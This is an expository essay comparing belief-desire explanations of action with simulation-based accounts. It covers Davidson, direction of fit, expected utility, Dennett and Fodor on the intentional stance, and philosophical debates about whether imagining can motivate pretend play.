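# Belief-desire psychology and simulation-based accounts of action: what each can and cannot explain

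## What is a belief-desire explanation, and what does "simulation" mean here?

Belief-desire psychology is the ordinary practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and what they want. If Ana takes an umbrella to work, someone might explain that she wants to stay dry and thinks it will rain. Philosophers call this a belief-desire explanation. It explains an action by a desire for some outcome and a belief that the action would bring it about. The belief about means ("the umbrella will keep me dry") is an instrumental belief. Beliefs and desires are the best-known propositional attitudes, the mental states that people report with a "that" clause, as in "Ana believes that it is raining".

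A rival family of accounts describes choice as scenario simulation. The agent imagines what would happen under each option, compares the results, and takes the option whose result looks best. Nanay (2016), in *The Role of Imagination in Decision-Making*, for example, holds that people decide by comparing imagined outcomes. Whether the two accounts compete depends on what the older belief-desire account commits its defenders to. That account combines several claims, and someone could accept some of them and reject others.

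### Having a reason and acting on it

The standard modern version comes from "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", a 1963 paper by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, reprinted in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson held that when someone does something for a reason, that person has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that this action is of that kind. He called the pair the primary reason for the action. He used "pro attitude" broadly, to cover wants, urges, moral views, aesthetic principles and passing fancies. The term does not imply approval. In one of Davidson's examples, a man has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint but never thinks it worth doing.

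The belief and desire make the action reasonable, at least in the thin sense that there was something to be said for it from the agent's point of view. But they do so only under some descriptions of the action. Davidson imagines someone who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action. The wish for light explains the action when it is described as flipping the switch, but not when it is described as alerting the prowler.

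Davidson's more disputed claim was that the belief-desire pair also causes the action. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, an essay on the history of the dispute, many of his contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not cause anything.

Davidson's argument depends on the word "because". Suppose a man exercises, wants to lose weight, and thinks exercise will do it. He may still have exercised for some other reason, such as a friend's dare. Anyone who thinks that reasons explain actions without causing them has to say what "he exercised *because* he wanted to lose weight" adds to "he exercised *and* he wanted to lose weight". Another of Davidson's cases has the same structure. Someone poisons Charles, wants to spare him pain, and also wants him out of the way. Either desire would make the poisoning intelligible, but which one the poisoner acted on is a further fact, and the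 poisoner may be wrong about it.

Davidson acknowledged that this argument relies on the lack of a better account. His opponent A. I. Melden had proposed an alternative, that a reason explains an action by placing it in a wider pattern. For example, if a driver approaches a turn, knows that he ought to signal and how to do it, and raises his arm, then he is signaling. Davidson replied that all of this could be true even if the driver raised his arm for another reason, such as to wave to a friend. The pattern explains the action only if it already includes the fact that he raised his arm because he was turning.

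Melden also argued that a reason cannot cause an action, because a cause must be logically distinct from its effect and a reason is too closely tied to the action it explains. Davidson answered that logical connections hold between descriptions, while causation holds between events. For example, "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is a logical truth, but the fire still had a cause.

Others objected that reasons cannot be causes because no laws connect them to actions. On a view that goes back to Hume, like causes have like effects, yet two people who face the same threat may do quite different things. Davidson accepted that nobody can sharpen everyday generalisations about reasons into laws that predict accurately, but he denied that this prevents reasons from being causes. Someone who watches a rock break a window knows what broke it without having a law that predicts which blows break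 which windows. Davidson thought that if reasons cause actions, some law covers each case, but that law may well use neurological or physical vocabulary and not mention reasons at all.

Having a belief and desire that cause what one does is not enough for acting for a reason. Davidson's counterexample, from a 1973 essay, is a climber who holds another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and believes that letting go would do it, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip slips. His belief and desire gave him a reason to let go and caused the slip, but he did not let go for that reason. The belief and desire have to cause the action in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is. An account of the process of choosing could add something here.

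*How verbal reports of desire may mislead* sets out a plainer objection to the desire half, which is that people get out of bed, do the chores and keep burdensome promises without wanting to. Davidson's broad use of "pro attitude" answers this, since a sense of duty counts as one. But if every intentional action shows that the agent had some pro attitude, then "she wanted to" adds almost nothing to "she did it on purpose". Davidson granted that such a reason gives minimal information. The explanation becomes informative when it names *which* attitude it was, because that attitude should turn up again in what the agent feels and in other things the agent does.

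### What makes a state a belief or a desire

Ana can believe that it is raining, and she can want it to be raining. The belief and the desire have the same content. On the usual view, they differ in direction of fit: a belief should match the world, whereas an agent with a desire tries to make the world match it.

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. Suppose both lists say butter, but the basket contains margarine. The shopper's mistake is in what he did, and he cannot fix it by correcting his list, whereas the detective's mistake is in his record.

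Anscombe's case concerns where the mistake lies. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), described the difference in terms of cause and effect. Roughly, a belief that *p* tends to disappear when the believer perceives that not-*p*, while a desire that *p* tends to persist and disposes the person to bring *p* about. A farmer who sees dust will stop believing that the field is wet, but one who wants it to be wet will keep that desire and open the irrigation valve.

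The two versions usually agree, but not always. A stubborn believer may look straight at the dust and go on believing. The mistake is still in the belief, so it passes Anscombe's test, but Smith's version would lead us to expect the belief to give way. Critics have a fair point that "direction of fit" covers more than one distinction.

Smith's version belongs to a wider view, functionalism, on which a state counts as a belief or a desire because of its causal role, meaning what tends to produce it and what it tends to produce in combination with other states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* lists Fodor, an American philosopher of mind, among the early proponents, and notes that on this view it does not matter what a state is physically made of. In 1972, David Lewis proposed a way to find these roles, in a passage that Gall (2014) reproduces in *Commonsense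 Psychology*. Lewis treats common sense as a theory that introduces its own terms. The theory consists of all the platitudes that everyone knows about how stimuli, mental states and movements cause one another, and "belief" and "desire" name whatever states play the roles those platitudes describe.

The platitudes about Ana's belief that it will rain would be roughly these: dark clouds and gloomy forecasts tend to produce it, it tends to make her think the picnic is off, and, together with a desire to stay dry, it tends to make her carry an umbrella. The last platitude has to mention a desire because we can predict behaviour from a belief only in combination with a desire. Someone who expects rain and wants to get soaked will leave the umbrella at home.

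### The same account with numbers

A primary reason shows an action as falling under one desire. Most choices set desires against each other, and Davidson warned that a serious theory for predicting action would have to weigh them. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, does this by giving beliefs and desires degrees. Belief becomes probability. Desire becomes utility, a number for how good or bad an outcome is by the agent's lights. The worth of an action *a* is then its expected utility:

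$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

The theory scores each action *a* by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome *o* by the probability of *o* given that the agent does *a*, then adding up the products. It recommends the action with the highest total.

Suppose Ana puts the probability of rain at 0.4. Carrying the umbrella lowers her utility by 1 whatever the weather, getting wet would lower it by 5, and the umbrella keeps her dry.

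| | Rain (0.4) | No rain (0.6) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Leave it at home | −5 | 0 | −2 |

Leaving it at home comes to 0.4 × (−5) + 0.6 × 0 = −2. Carrying it comes to −1, so she carries it.

More generally, she should carry the umbrella whenever the probability of rain times the disutility of getting wet exceeds the disutility of carrying it. With disutilities of 5 and 1, she should carry it when the probability of rain is above 0.2. A forecast of 0.1 would change her choice, because leaving the umbrella would then have an expected utility of −0.5, compared with −1 for carrying it. A good coat that reduced the disutility of getting wet from 5 to 2 would also change her choice, because leaving the umbrella at the original probability of 0.4 would then have an expected utility of −0.8.

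Nanay describes the central claim of the belief-desire model as a comparison of how likely each action is to satisfy the agent's desires. Unless the comparison also takes into account how strong the desires are, it would give the wrong answer in Ana's case. Leaving the umbrella gives her a 0.6 chance of getting everything she wants, dry clothes and free hands, while carrying it gives her no chance of getting both. She should still carry it, because getting wet is so much worse than having an umbrella in her hand.

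The example also shows how little a single action reveals. Suppose an observer sees Ana pick up the umbrella and knows that she rates the bother of carrying it at 1. The observer can infer only that the probability she gives to rain, multiplied by how bad she finds getting wet, is at least 1. She might think rain is almost certain and mildly dislike getting wet (0.9 × 2), or think rain is unlikely and hate getting wet (0.1 × 20). To tell these apart, the observer needs to see more of her choices, ideally when the forecast changes but her tastes do not.

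The formula does not require Ana to multiply anything. Davidson similarly offered the syllogism built from a primary reason as part of his analysis of acting for a reason, not as a record of the agent's reasoning. Many different processes could produce choices that fit the equation, perhaps including picturing a wet walk and a dry one.

### What the framework does well

The first success of belief-desire explanation is in predicting what people will do when their beliefs are wrong. Dennett (1981) opens *True Believers* with a Somerset Maugham story in which a servant meets Death in the market in Baghdad, mistakes her startled gesture for a threat, and gallops off to Samarra to escape. Death was startled to see him in Baghdad because she had an appointment with him that night in Samarra. Dennett uses the story to make a point about fate, but it also illustrates how beliefs help us predict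 actions. If we considered only the facts and the servant's desire to live, we would expect him to stay away from Samarra. When we use his beliefs instead of the facts, we correctly predict that he will ride there.

The framework also covers cases that nobody has met before. *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) gives an everyday example. Steve wants a banana, and he believes that there are none at home and some at the local grocery store. Anyone who knows this can explain why he has just gone out, predict where he is heading, and meet him there, without any record of his past banana purchases. Beliefs and desires can also be recombined to make new predictions. If Steve believed that a neighbour had a spare bunch, we would expect him to go next door. If he wanted stamps and believed that the post office sold them, we would expect him to go there.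 Ten things to want and ten places to look for them yield a hundred predictions, whereas a list of stimuli and responses would need a separate entry for each.

A belief-desire explanation also supports claims about what the agent would have done if his attitudes had been different. If Steve went out because he thought the store had bananas, then, other things being equal, he would have stayed at home had he thought it was sold out. Davidson's "because" matters here, since Steve could have had the same desire and belief but gone out to escape a noisy flatmate. His attitudes would fit his action just as well, but it would be false that thinking the store was sold out would have kept him at home.

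### What the success shows

Fodor built an argument on successes of this kind in *Psychosemantics* (1987). A stranger telephones from Arizona and asks him to lecture there the following Tuesday. Fodor accepts and names his flight, and the stranger can then count on finding him at the airport when it lands. The stranger can predict this by attributing a few beliefs and intentions to Fodor, but no one could in practice predict it from physics. Such predictions succeed so regularly that people notice the method only when it fails. Fodor concluded that a scheme that predicts this well, and has no serious competitor, is probably true, and so that people really do have inner states that have content, cause behaviour, and roughly obey the generalisations of common sense.

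*Jerry Fodor's Psychosemantics*, a review of the book, puts the burden of proof on Fodor's opponents, who would have to show that no respectable science could posit states such as beliefs and desires. They have mostly offered two arguments. The first concerns supervenience. If what a belief is about depends partly on the world outside the head, it is hard to see how that content can have effects inside it. The second concerns holism. If the content of each belief depends on all the others, perhaps no two people ever share one. Gall instead attacks the premise of the argument for such states. In her view, everyday talk of belief and desire is a practice of explanation and has never been even a rough scientific theory. If she is right, the success of the practice does not confirm a theory of belief and desire.

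The airport case supports the weaker claim that something in Fodor must preserve the commitment from the telephone call until Tuesday and connect it with a particular flight. It does not show that his head contains a separate item for each belief the stranger attributes to him.

Dennett starts from the same predictive success and draws a different conclusion. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We take the physical stance when we predict from its constitution and the laws of physics. We take the design stance when we assume that it will work as designed, as people do when they trust an alarm clock without knowing what is inside it. We take the intentional stance when we treat it as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purposes, and predict that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. Dennett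 holds that to have beliefs is just to be a system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively from the intentional stance.

Dennett denies that this makes beliefs merely a matter of interpretation. An observer is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact. His best argument is a prediction contest between an Earthling and a Martian with unlimited powers of physical calculation. They observe Mrs Gardner answer the telephone, ask whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and suggest picking up a bottle of wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon pull up with two people in it, one of them holding a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by tracking every particle, including those involved in a near-collision five miles away. Without the concepts of belief and desire,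 the Martian would find the Earthling's success miraculous. He would also miss the fact that many different finger movements and sounds would have made the same call, with the same result.

To keep his test from letting in too much, Dennett excludes objects whose behaviour we can predict just as well without attributing beliefs and desires to them. A lectern stays where it would stay if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to remain there, but we could already predict that it would stay put. Dennett allows thermostats a handful of belief-like states, but these are only barely about the temperature of a room, because the same control mechanism, connected to other equipment, would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If the device gained eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, fewer and fewer other jobs would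 suit it, and its states would come to be about heat and about this room. So Dennett's test constrains what goes on inside a system, even though it looks purely external.

Dennett and Fodor disagree about cases where prediction fails. Suppose a man in a bar phones a biologist to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds. When he hears that they are not, he says "Damn!" Did he believe that rabbits were birds? If beliefs are inner states of the kind Fodor had in mind, there should be an answer in the man's head, however hard it is to find. On Dennett's view, when no interpretation fits a person's words and actions well, there may be no fact about exactly what that person believes.

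### Two uses of the word "simulation"

Scenario simulation is a claim about how agents choose. The term "simulation" is also used for a different claim, about mindreading, which means attributing mental states to others in order to explain or predict what they do. According to the simulation theory of mindreading, people understand others by running their own decision-making on the other person's situation. The competing view is that they apply a tacit theory of how minds work.

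A chess player can use both kinds of simulation. In scenario simulation, the player pictures the board after a knight move, then after a bishop move, and prefers the first position. In simulation as mindreading, the player guesses the opponent's reply by imagining sitting on the other side of the board with the opponent's aims and deciding what to do from there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses nearly the same example to illustrate mindreading.

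The two claims are logically independent, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. If people chose by following fixed rules and never pictured an outcome, they could still predict others by applying those same rules to the other person's situation, and the simulation theory of mindreading would be true of them. If instead everyone chose by imagining outcomes but predicted other people from generalisations such as "people who are afraid of dogs cross the road", scenario simulation would be true and the simulation theory of mindreading false. The word "simulation" was causing trouble even within the study of mindreading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that in 1997 Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols urged researchers to replace it with finer-grained terms.

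### Three questions

Belief-desire explanation easily fits the example of Ana and her umbrella. It fits less well when someone ties a shoelace, and Nanay reports the complaint that explaining every such movement by a belief and a desire over-intellectualises the mind. Scenario simulation is also limited here, since people do not seem to imagine alternative ways of doing this.

The accounts need not predict different behaviour in the umbrella case. An agent who imagines the wet walk and the dry one, and gives each the right weight, will make the choice that follows from the formula. If that were true in every case, simulation would seem more like a description of how belief and desire operate than a rival to them. If imagining distorts the weights in some regular way, experiments could distinguish the accounts.

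Dennett was willing to say that a chess computer declines to take a knight because it knows that it would lose its rook. A reader who sides with Fodor will want to know which states inside the machine have that content and whether they produce the move. The choice between these views matters for arguments about the risks of AI. In a discussion on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, under the heading *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter*, one participant accepts the intentional stance as an account of the human concept of agency but doubts that it can support such arguments. The participant thinks they need something more, such as details of the mechanism or of the biases that training builds in.

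## Can imagining something move a person to act without a matching belief?

Ana carries an umbrella because she believes it will rain. A child pretending to be a thirsty elephant hangs one arm over a chair and slurps. He imagines, but does not believe, that he is an elephant, that his arm is a trunk and that the chair is a pail of water. If imagining moves him the way believing moves Ana, then belief is not the only state that can combine with a desire to produce an action.

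Nobody in this dispute thinks the child believes what he imagines. They disagree about whether he acts on some other belief, such as the belief that he is playing a game in which the chair is a pail.

### Velleman's elephant

The example comes from David Velleman's essay "On the Aim of Belief" (2000), which attacks the motivational view of belief. On that view, a state counts as a belief just because it disposes a person to do things that would satisfy his desires if its content were true. In *Imagination and the motivational view of belief*, O'Brien (2005) tightened the definition by requiring the state to have this effect by itself, given a fixed set of desires. Otherwise perceptions would count as beliefs, since someone who sees a pail usually comes to believe that there is a pail, and that belief disposes him to act.

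Velleman's general argument, as O'Brien reconstructs it, starts from the idea that people regard something as true when they believe, suppose, assume or imagine it. To regard something as true is to represent it in a way that disposes one to behave as if it were true. Imagining and believing therefore share this motivating role, so the role cannot be what makes a state a belief.

Velleman's main example is a child pretending to be an elephant. According to Velleman, the child imagines weighing a ton and having floppy ears, and then waits to "see how he is disposed to behave". On the alternative view, the child works out how elephants behave and then tries to put on a convincing show. Velleman called that picture "depressingly unchildlike", and Kind (2011), in *The Puzzle of Imaginative Desire*, named the complaint "the depressing objection". Velleman also gave examples from outside play.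 People mutter to themselves during imagined conversations, and someone in a metal cage high above the ground may know that the cage is secure but imagine falling and cling to the bars.

Velleman concluded that belief differs from imagining in how the mind regulates it. He said that belief aims at truth, meaning that the processes that form and revise our beliefs have the function of making them true. No such processes regulate what we imagine.

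Van Leeuwen (2009), in *The Motivational Role of Belief*, objects that "the same motivating role" can mean two things. On one reading, believing something and imagining it have all the same characteristic effects on behaviour. To test this reading, he describes Josh, who inherits one of two houses from his uncle, either one with an ocean view or a small inland one in an area full of rats. Whichever house Josh gets, he believes that he has it and vividly imagines having the other. If he gets the beach house, he looks for deals on surfboards, and if he gets the inland house, he looks for an exterminator. He has the same two thoughts in both cases, but he acts on the one he believes.

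The claim could instead be that imagining *sometimes* combines with a desire in the way that belief does. Van Leeuwen accepts this, but it is too weak for Velleman's purpose, because belief might still differ from imagining in its other effects on action. If so, we could tell the two apart without appealing to belief's aim at truth. Belief may well aim at truth, and Van Leeuwen suspects that some version of this idea is right, but the elephant example doesn't show it.

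### Explaining pretence with beliefs and desires

In *Mindreading* (2003), Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich tried to explain pretence without giving imagination any direct control over action. They put imaginings in a separate store, which they called the possible world box. A "box" in this literature is a functional role, not a place in the brain. What is in the belief box guides action, and what is in the possible world box only describes a way things might be. Applied to the elephant, their account goes like this:

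1. The child puts a starting premise, "I am an elephant", into the possible world box.
2. Other mental processes fill in the story. He has a trunk, he is thirsty, he lowers his trunk into a pail.
3. As the story unfolds, he forms a conditional belief: if he were an elephant, he would (or might) lower his trunk into a pail.
4. He wants to behave in roughly the way he would behave if he were an elephant.
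5. The conditional belief and this desire together make him lower his arm.

Nichols and Stich compare this to ordinary copying. If Nichols walks around jerkily, saying "Chugga chugga, choo choo", Stich can do the same because he believes Nichols did it and wants to behave similarly. The word "roughly" in step 4 matters because, as Kind notes, someone who pretends there is a burglar in the basement does not actually call the police.

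This is belief mediation in its strict form, since imagining affects action only through a belief. Van Leeuwen (2011) points out in *Imagination Is Where the Action Is* that, on this view, the child would make exactly the same movements if we took away all his imaginings and left him his conditional beliefs.

The main problem is with those conditional beliefs. Van Leeuwen once watched two improvisers act out a duel by pretending to mount pterodactyls and joust. Presumably neither believed "if I were in a duel, I would mount a pterodactyl". A student with a bad grade can pretend to shoot her professor without believing that she would ever shoot him. Someone pretending to be a doctor can choose whether to perform the surgery or refuse. If her action has to come from a belief about what she would do as a doctor, then by choosing the action she also chooses the belief, without any evidence for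 it.

The "might" in step 3 helps explain what the doctor does. She can believe that she might operate and that she might refuse, and then do whichever seems more fun. The "might" helps less with the pterodactyls, and not at all with pretence inside pretence. If an adult pretends to be a child who is pretending to be a dinosaur, the conditional belief would have to be "if I were a child, then if I were a dinosaur, I would hunt", and it is hard to know what that means.

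Pretenders also do things they do not think the real creature does. Tyler Doggett and Andy Egan, critics of Nichols and Stich, mention people who play the undead by walking stiffly with their arms out, perhaps with no beliefs about how the undead behave. Schellenberg (2013), in *Belief and Desire in Imagination and Immersion*, notes that children pretending to be roosters say "cockadoodledoo" in English, "kikerikii" in German and "ghooghoolighooghoo" in Farsi, though roosters presumably sound much the same everywhere.

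Kind answers that one formula need not cover every case. Some children want to behave as the animal would, others want to follow the conventions of the game, and her younger son sometimes just wants to do whatever his brother is doing. All of these are ordinary desires. She is probably right that the desires vary, but this variety makes pretense harder to predict. Nichols and Stich's formula lets us predict what a pretender will do from what he believes about elephants. If we can instead choose the desire after seeing what he did, we can explain almost any movement, and the explanation is informative only when the same desire also explains other things he does.

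Her reply to the "unchildlike" complaint is more convincing. The beliefs and desires need not be conscious, and spelling out any explanation makes what it explains less charming. Listing the beliefs and desires behind a lover's behaviour makes it sound unromantic, but the list may still be correct.

### Arms, trunks and chairs

O'Brien agrees with Velleman that the child acts on his imaginings and is not trying to appear like an elephant, but she denies that the imaginings do what beliefs do. A child can lie still in bed and imagine wandering the plains of Africa as an elephant, so to pretend, he must also want to act out what he imagines. Because he can only move his own body among the things really in the room, he also has to let his arm stand for the trunk and the chair for the pail, and he has to believe that he has an arm and that the chair is within reach. O'Brien calls this "draping"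 the imaginings over the real world.

Velleman could reply that the child's imagining is already about the real objects, because he imagines *of his arm* that it is a trunk. O'Brien argues that the corresponding belief would have effects that pretending does not. If she came to believe that she, Lucy O'Brien, was an elephant, she would probably resign from her job, break the news to her family and buy a new bed. She also doubts that the child regards it as true that his arm is a trunk, since nothing could be both. He may simply see his arm *as* a trunk, the way people see a cloud as a camel. And his imagining still depends on beliefs about arms and chairs.

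That last point is weaker than it seems, because Ana's belief that it will rain doesn't move her to act by itself either. She also needs beliefs about what umbrellas do and where hers is. Nearly every belief leads to action only in combination with other beliefs. Still, the child's imaginings need beliefs to produce action, while Ana's beliefs can apparently produce it without imagination, though anyone who thinks that people choose by imagining outcomes will dispute this.

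O'Brien also finds an ambiguity in the general argument. To "behave as if it were true" that one is an elephant can mean behaving as one would if one took it to be true, or behaving *merely* as if it were true, without taking it to be so. Believers do the first and pretenders do the second, so the argument does not show that belief and imagining share a motivating role. But she does not endorse the motivational view, because she thinks states more primitive than belief might also guide action in the way that view requires.

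In his 2009 paper on belief, Van Leeuwen argues that whether imagining leads to action depends on what the person believes. As a boy, he and his friend Chris pretended to be heroes in a magical kingdom, fighting monsters with sticks for swords. When Chris called out that he was stuck in a muddy field, Van Leeuwen told him to use his magic powers. Chris replied, "No, I'm *really* stuck," and Van Leeuwen stopped playing and went to pull him out. On his view, imagining a monster and wanting to escape made him stab the air, without an intervening conditional belief, but only because he believed he was playing. He thinks he would have sat still if he had imagined the same monster in church, where he would not have had that belief.

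He argues that we must recognize which setting we are in through a *belief*. Imaginings guide action only in the right setting, so if the boy relied on another imagining to recognize the setting, he would need a further state to recognize whether the setting was right for that one, and so on without end. Only a state that guides action in every setting can stop the regress, and belief is such a state.

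### Desire-like imagining

The explanation has a problem with desire as well as belief. The child with his arm over the chair may not be thirsty, and it is unclear whether he wants to drink or only to pretend to drink.

Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft, in *Recreative Minds* (2002), and Doggett and Egan, in "Wanting Things You Don't Want" (2007), say that the child in the elephant game may have neither desire. They propose a desire-like imagining, which Doggett and Egan call an i-desire, that relates to desire as ordinary imagining relates to belief. Having an i-desire is different from imagining that one has a desire. A reader of *Harry Potter* who imagines that she wants Gryffindor to win is imagining something about herself, whereas an i-desire that Gryffindor win is about Gryffindor. In the elephant game, the child i-desires to drink, imagines there is water in the pail, and lowers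 his arm.

Currie and Ravenscroft came to this idea from the simulation theory of mindreading. If we predict what other people will do by running our own decision-making on their situation, we need stand-ins for their desires as well as their beliefs, and the same stand-ins might explain pretence. Doggett and Egan were dissatisfied with Nichols and Stich's account, and they also wanted to explain emotions about fiction. For example, adults watching *Peter Pan* seem to want Tinker Bell to live, although they know she does not exist.

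Kind thinks that these are ordinary desires, and that i-desires make pretence harder to explain. Suppose a child flaps her arms while pretending to be a bird. If she i-desires only to flap her arms, it is odd that she i-desires so little when she can imagine whatever she likes. If she i-desires to fly, we would expect her to take running starts and jump. But Doggett and Egan hold that an i-desire leads people to make something *fictional*, not to make it true. A child who i-desires to fly needs only to make it fictional that she is flying, and in most games flapping is enough. Kind considers a version of this reply in which the child i-desires only to flap, and objects that young children do not know the conventions of pretence well enough to limit their i-desires in that way. The objection is weaker if the child i-desires to fly and the conventions affect only how she acts it out.

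Kind also points to how parents respond when a child misbehaves while pretending. If her son bites her while pretending to be a terrible monster, saying "We don't bite" doesn't help, because he will answer that terrible monsters do. She has to explain that he should not want to be *that* much like a monster. We do not usually hold people responsible for what they merely imagine, so she concludes that a real desire moved him. A defender of i-desires could reply that she is blaming him for biting, and for not holding back, whatever mental state led him to do it.

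Van Leeuwen objects to using i-desires to explain both action and emotion for a different reason. Someone who finds Limburger cheese disgusting can still pretend to eat a plate of it. We need an i-desire to eat the cheese to explain the pretend eating, and an i-desire never to eat it to explain the disgust. An account that uses i-desires for both purposes should explain why the first controls the person's hands and the second their feelings, rather than the reverse, but this one doesn't. The conflict between the i-desires is not itself an objection, since people often have conflicting desires.

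### Immersion

Belief-desire explanations look least natural when a child is absorbed in pretend play. In 1949, Gilbert Ryle described a child playing bears who knows in the well-lit drawing room that it is only a game, feels slightly anxious on the landing, and in the dark passage cannot be persuaded that he is safe.

Schellenberg calls this immersion. Someone who is immersed in a fiction is no longer aware of imagining. Schellenberg accepts O'Brien's point about the surroundings: a girl who plays a crocodile needs beliefs about her arms to use them as jaws. But Schellenberg thinks immersion shows that imagining and believing are the ends of a continuum. Someone might start by imagining that she is a talented wizard. As she gets absorbed, her state loses some functions typical of imagining and gains some typical of belief, until it is somewhere in between, like a shade between yellow and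 red. Good actors can move quickly in both directions along this continuum.

On this account, the girl wants to make it true *in the fiction* that she bites, and she can want this without being able to put it into words. The account does not add a new kind of desire.

In *The Imagination Box*, Liao and Doggett (2014) reply with an extreme case. When Jim Carrey played the comedian Andy Kaufman in *Man on the Moon*, a friend said that Carrey was himself on only two of the 85 days of shooting, and was Kaufman or Kaufman's alter ego, Tony Clifton, on the rest. If any actor ever came close to believing he was his character, Carrey did. Yet he kept track of the cameras, which Kaufman would have had no reason to do, since he was not making a film.

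Liao and Doggett also cite a study by Claire Golomb and Regina Kuersten in which an adult broke the rules while playing with three- and four-year-olds. The adult poured real water from a leaky "boat" onto a blue blanket that stood for the ocean, and bit into a Playdough cookie at a pretend picnic. The children were shocked. One asked, "Yuck, do you always eat Playdough?" If the children had half believed that it was a cookie, they argue, the bite should have made sense to them.

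This is the most direct evidence on either side, but it is limited. We don't know how absorbed each child was just before the adult took the bite, and the bite may have ended that absorption. Schellenberg could also say that the children kept a background belief that the cookie was Playdough, as the girl in her crocodile example keeps the belief that her arms are arms. But if that background belief determines what the children put in their mouths, the in-between state might explain how the game feels to them without explaining much of what they do.

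Liao and Doggett add that becoming immersed changes *what* a person thinks, and not only how. A mother whose daughter drags her into cops and robbers starts out believing "I am a mother pretending to be a cop" and ends up imagining "I am a cop". She never believed that she was a cop, so she has not moved from one attitude to another with the same content. They suggest that she becomes immersed by attending to the story and no longer attending to the fact that she is making it up. They do not develop this suggestion, and Ryle's boy is a problem for it, because reminding him that it is a game does not help, so he is not just inattentive. Perhaps his fear, like that of the man in the cage, does not depend on belief at all.

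They also challenge Schellenberg's account of desire. Ordinary desires combine with beliefs to produce action. If desires about what is true in a fiction combine with imaginings instead, they have a different function, which is what i-desires were supposed to have. But Schellenberg can answer this with the point she shares with O'Brien. The girl's desire to make it true in the fiction that she bites is an ordinary one, because it combines with an ordinary belief about means, that closing her arms will count as biting.

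### Van Leeuwen's integrated account

In his 2011 paper, Van Leeuwen argues that the imaginings closest to action are mental images and imagined movements, which mix with what the person sees. If you look at an empty chair and imagine Santa Claus sitting in it, you imagine him at a particular place in the room you see. In his view, his opponents have all focused on the wrong kind of imagining, treating it as a set of propositions stored apart from everything else.

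Van Leeuwen was jogging when he saw a skunk. He visualised it spraying, imagined a path across the street that would keep him clear of the spray, and ran along that path. To know how far to cross, he had to represent the real skunk and street in the same space as the imaginary spray. If he had only been pretending there was a skunk, almost the same representations would have guided him. The main differences are that he would have believed the skunk was imaginary and would not have expected to trip over it.

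Movement researchers call the imagined path a forward model, an internal prediction of what a motor command will do to the body. A mental image can affect the forward model by supplying something to act on, as when a child ducks a sword he pictures in his friend's empty hand. It can also supply something to copy, as when a charades player pictures a bird and flaps. The elephant child might do both, by picturing water in the chair and copying the swing of an imagined trunk.

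Beliefs and desires still help to determine what the child imagines, can stop him from acting on it, and record what the images are about. Van Leeuwen explains pretence inside pretence this way. In *Rebel Without a Cause*, James Dean plays a high-school student who pretends to be a married man looking for a house. An image of such a man guides Dean's voice, and Dean's beliefs record which story each line belongs to.

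The account also covers cases between pretence and ordinary action. Two people at a pool watch a good dive, shout "Ten!" and hold up ten fingers. An image of a judge has affected how they express their approval, though they have not decided to play judges. If pretence comes from one pair of boxes and ordinary action from another, it is hard to say which pair produced this behaviour.

Van Leeuwen cites studies in which seeing and imagining activate some of the same brain areas. He also mentions a 1910 experiment in which C. W. Perky asked people to imagine an object, such as a banana, while she secretly projected a faint image of it onto a screen. They took the projection for their own mental image. But the details of Van Leeuwen's account are still conjecture because, as far as he knows, nobody has rigorously tested whether images and perceptions merge during pretence, or whether an image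 can shape a movement by giving the body something to copy.

*Pretence, imagination and the motivation of (social and collective) action*, a short 2026 conference paper, raises the further difficulty that someone can daydream vividly about being in Spain and do nothing about it. Imagery alone therefore does not explain why pretence starts. Van Leeuwen can reply that beliefs and desires start it and that imagery shapes the movements. This brings him close to O'Brien, because his claim that no belief comes between the image and the movement is compatible with her claim that the child needs beliefs about his arm and the chair.

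The conference paper proposes a "Proustian" model, named after Joëlle Proust, a philosopher who works on how minds monitor their own states. On this model, an imagined way of acting moves us if we want the result and *endorse* that way of acting as likely to achieve it. We can endorse it by believing it is likely to work, but feeling that it is the right thing to do can be enough. Playing with others strengthens this feeling because their reactions confirm it. A child who has often seen people raise an arm as an elephant's trunk will feel that the gesture is right, even if he believes it looks nothing like an elephant.

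In the paper's main example, someone draws a dog for a friend, sees the friend frown, and changes the drawing while still believing that it was accurate. But the person wanted the friend to recognise the dog, and the frown is evidence that the friend does not, so an ordinary belief about the friend explains the change. And if a feeling of rightness does everything that a belief about means would do, a functionalist may reply that the feeling is such a belief. The paper sketches a possibility and reports no experiments, so it should be given little weight.

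### Reducing imagining to ordinary states

Peter Langland-Hassan takes the opposite approach in a 2020 book, arguing that there is no separate attitude of imagining for these theories to place. He thinks that imagining that something is so always consists of ordinary states such as beliefs, desires, judgements and intentions, though their content may differ from what we would say is imagined. On this view, a reader who imagines that Bernie Sanders is president because a novel says so is judging that he is president *in the novel*. In another context, the imagining might be a desire that he be elected. A child who imagines that a glob of mud is a pie believes that it is a pie *according to the game*. *On the Irreducibility of Attitudinal Imagining* (Chasid, 2025) sets out this proposal and argues against it.

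This avoids the worst problems with conditional beliefs. The improvisers only need to believe that they are riding pterodactyls in this scene, which is true because they have just made it so, and not that duellists ride pterodactyls. Pretence inside pretence also makes sense, because it can be true in an adult's game that she is a child who, in the child's own game, is a dinosaur.

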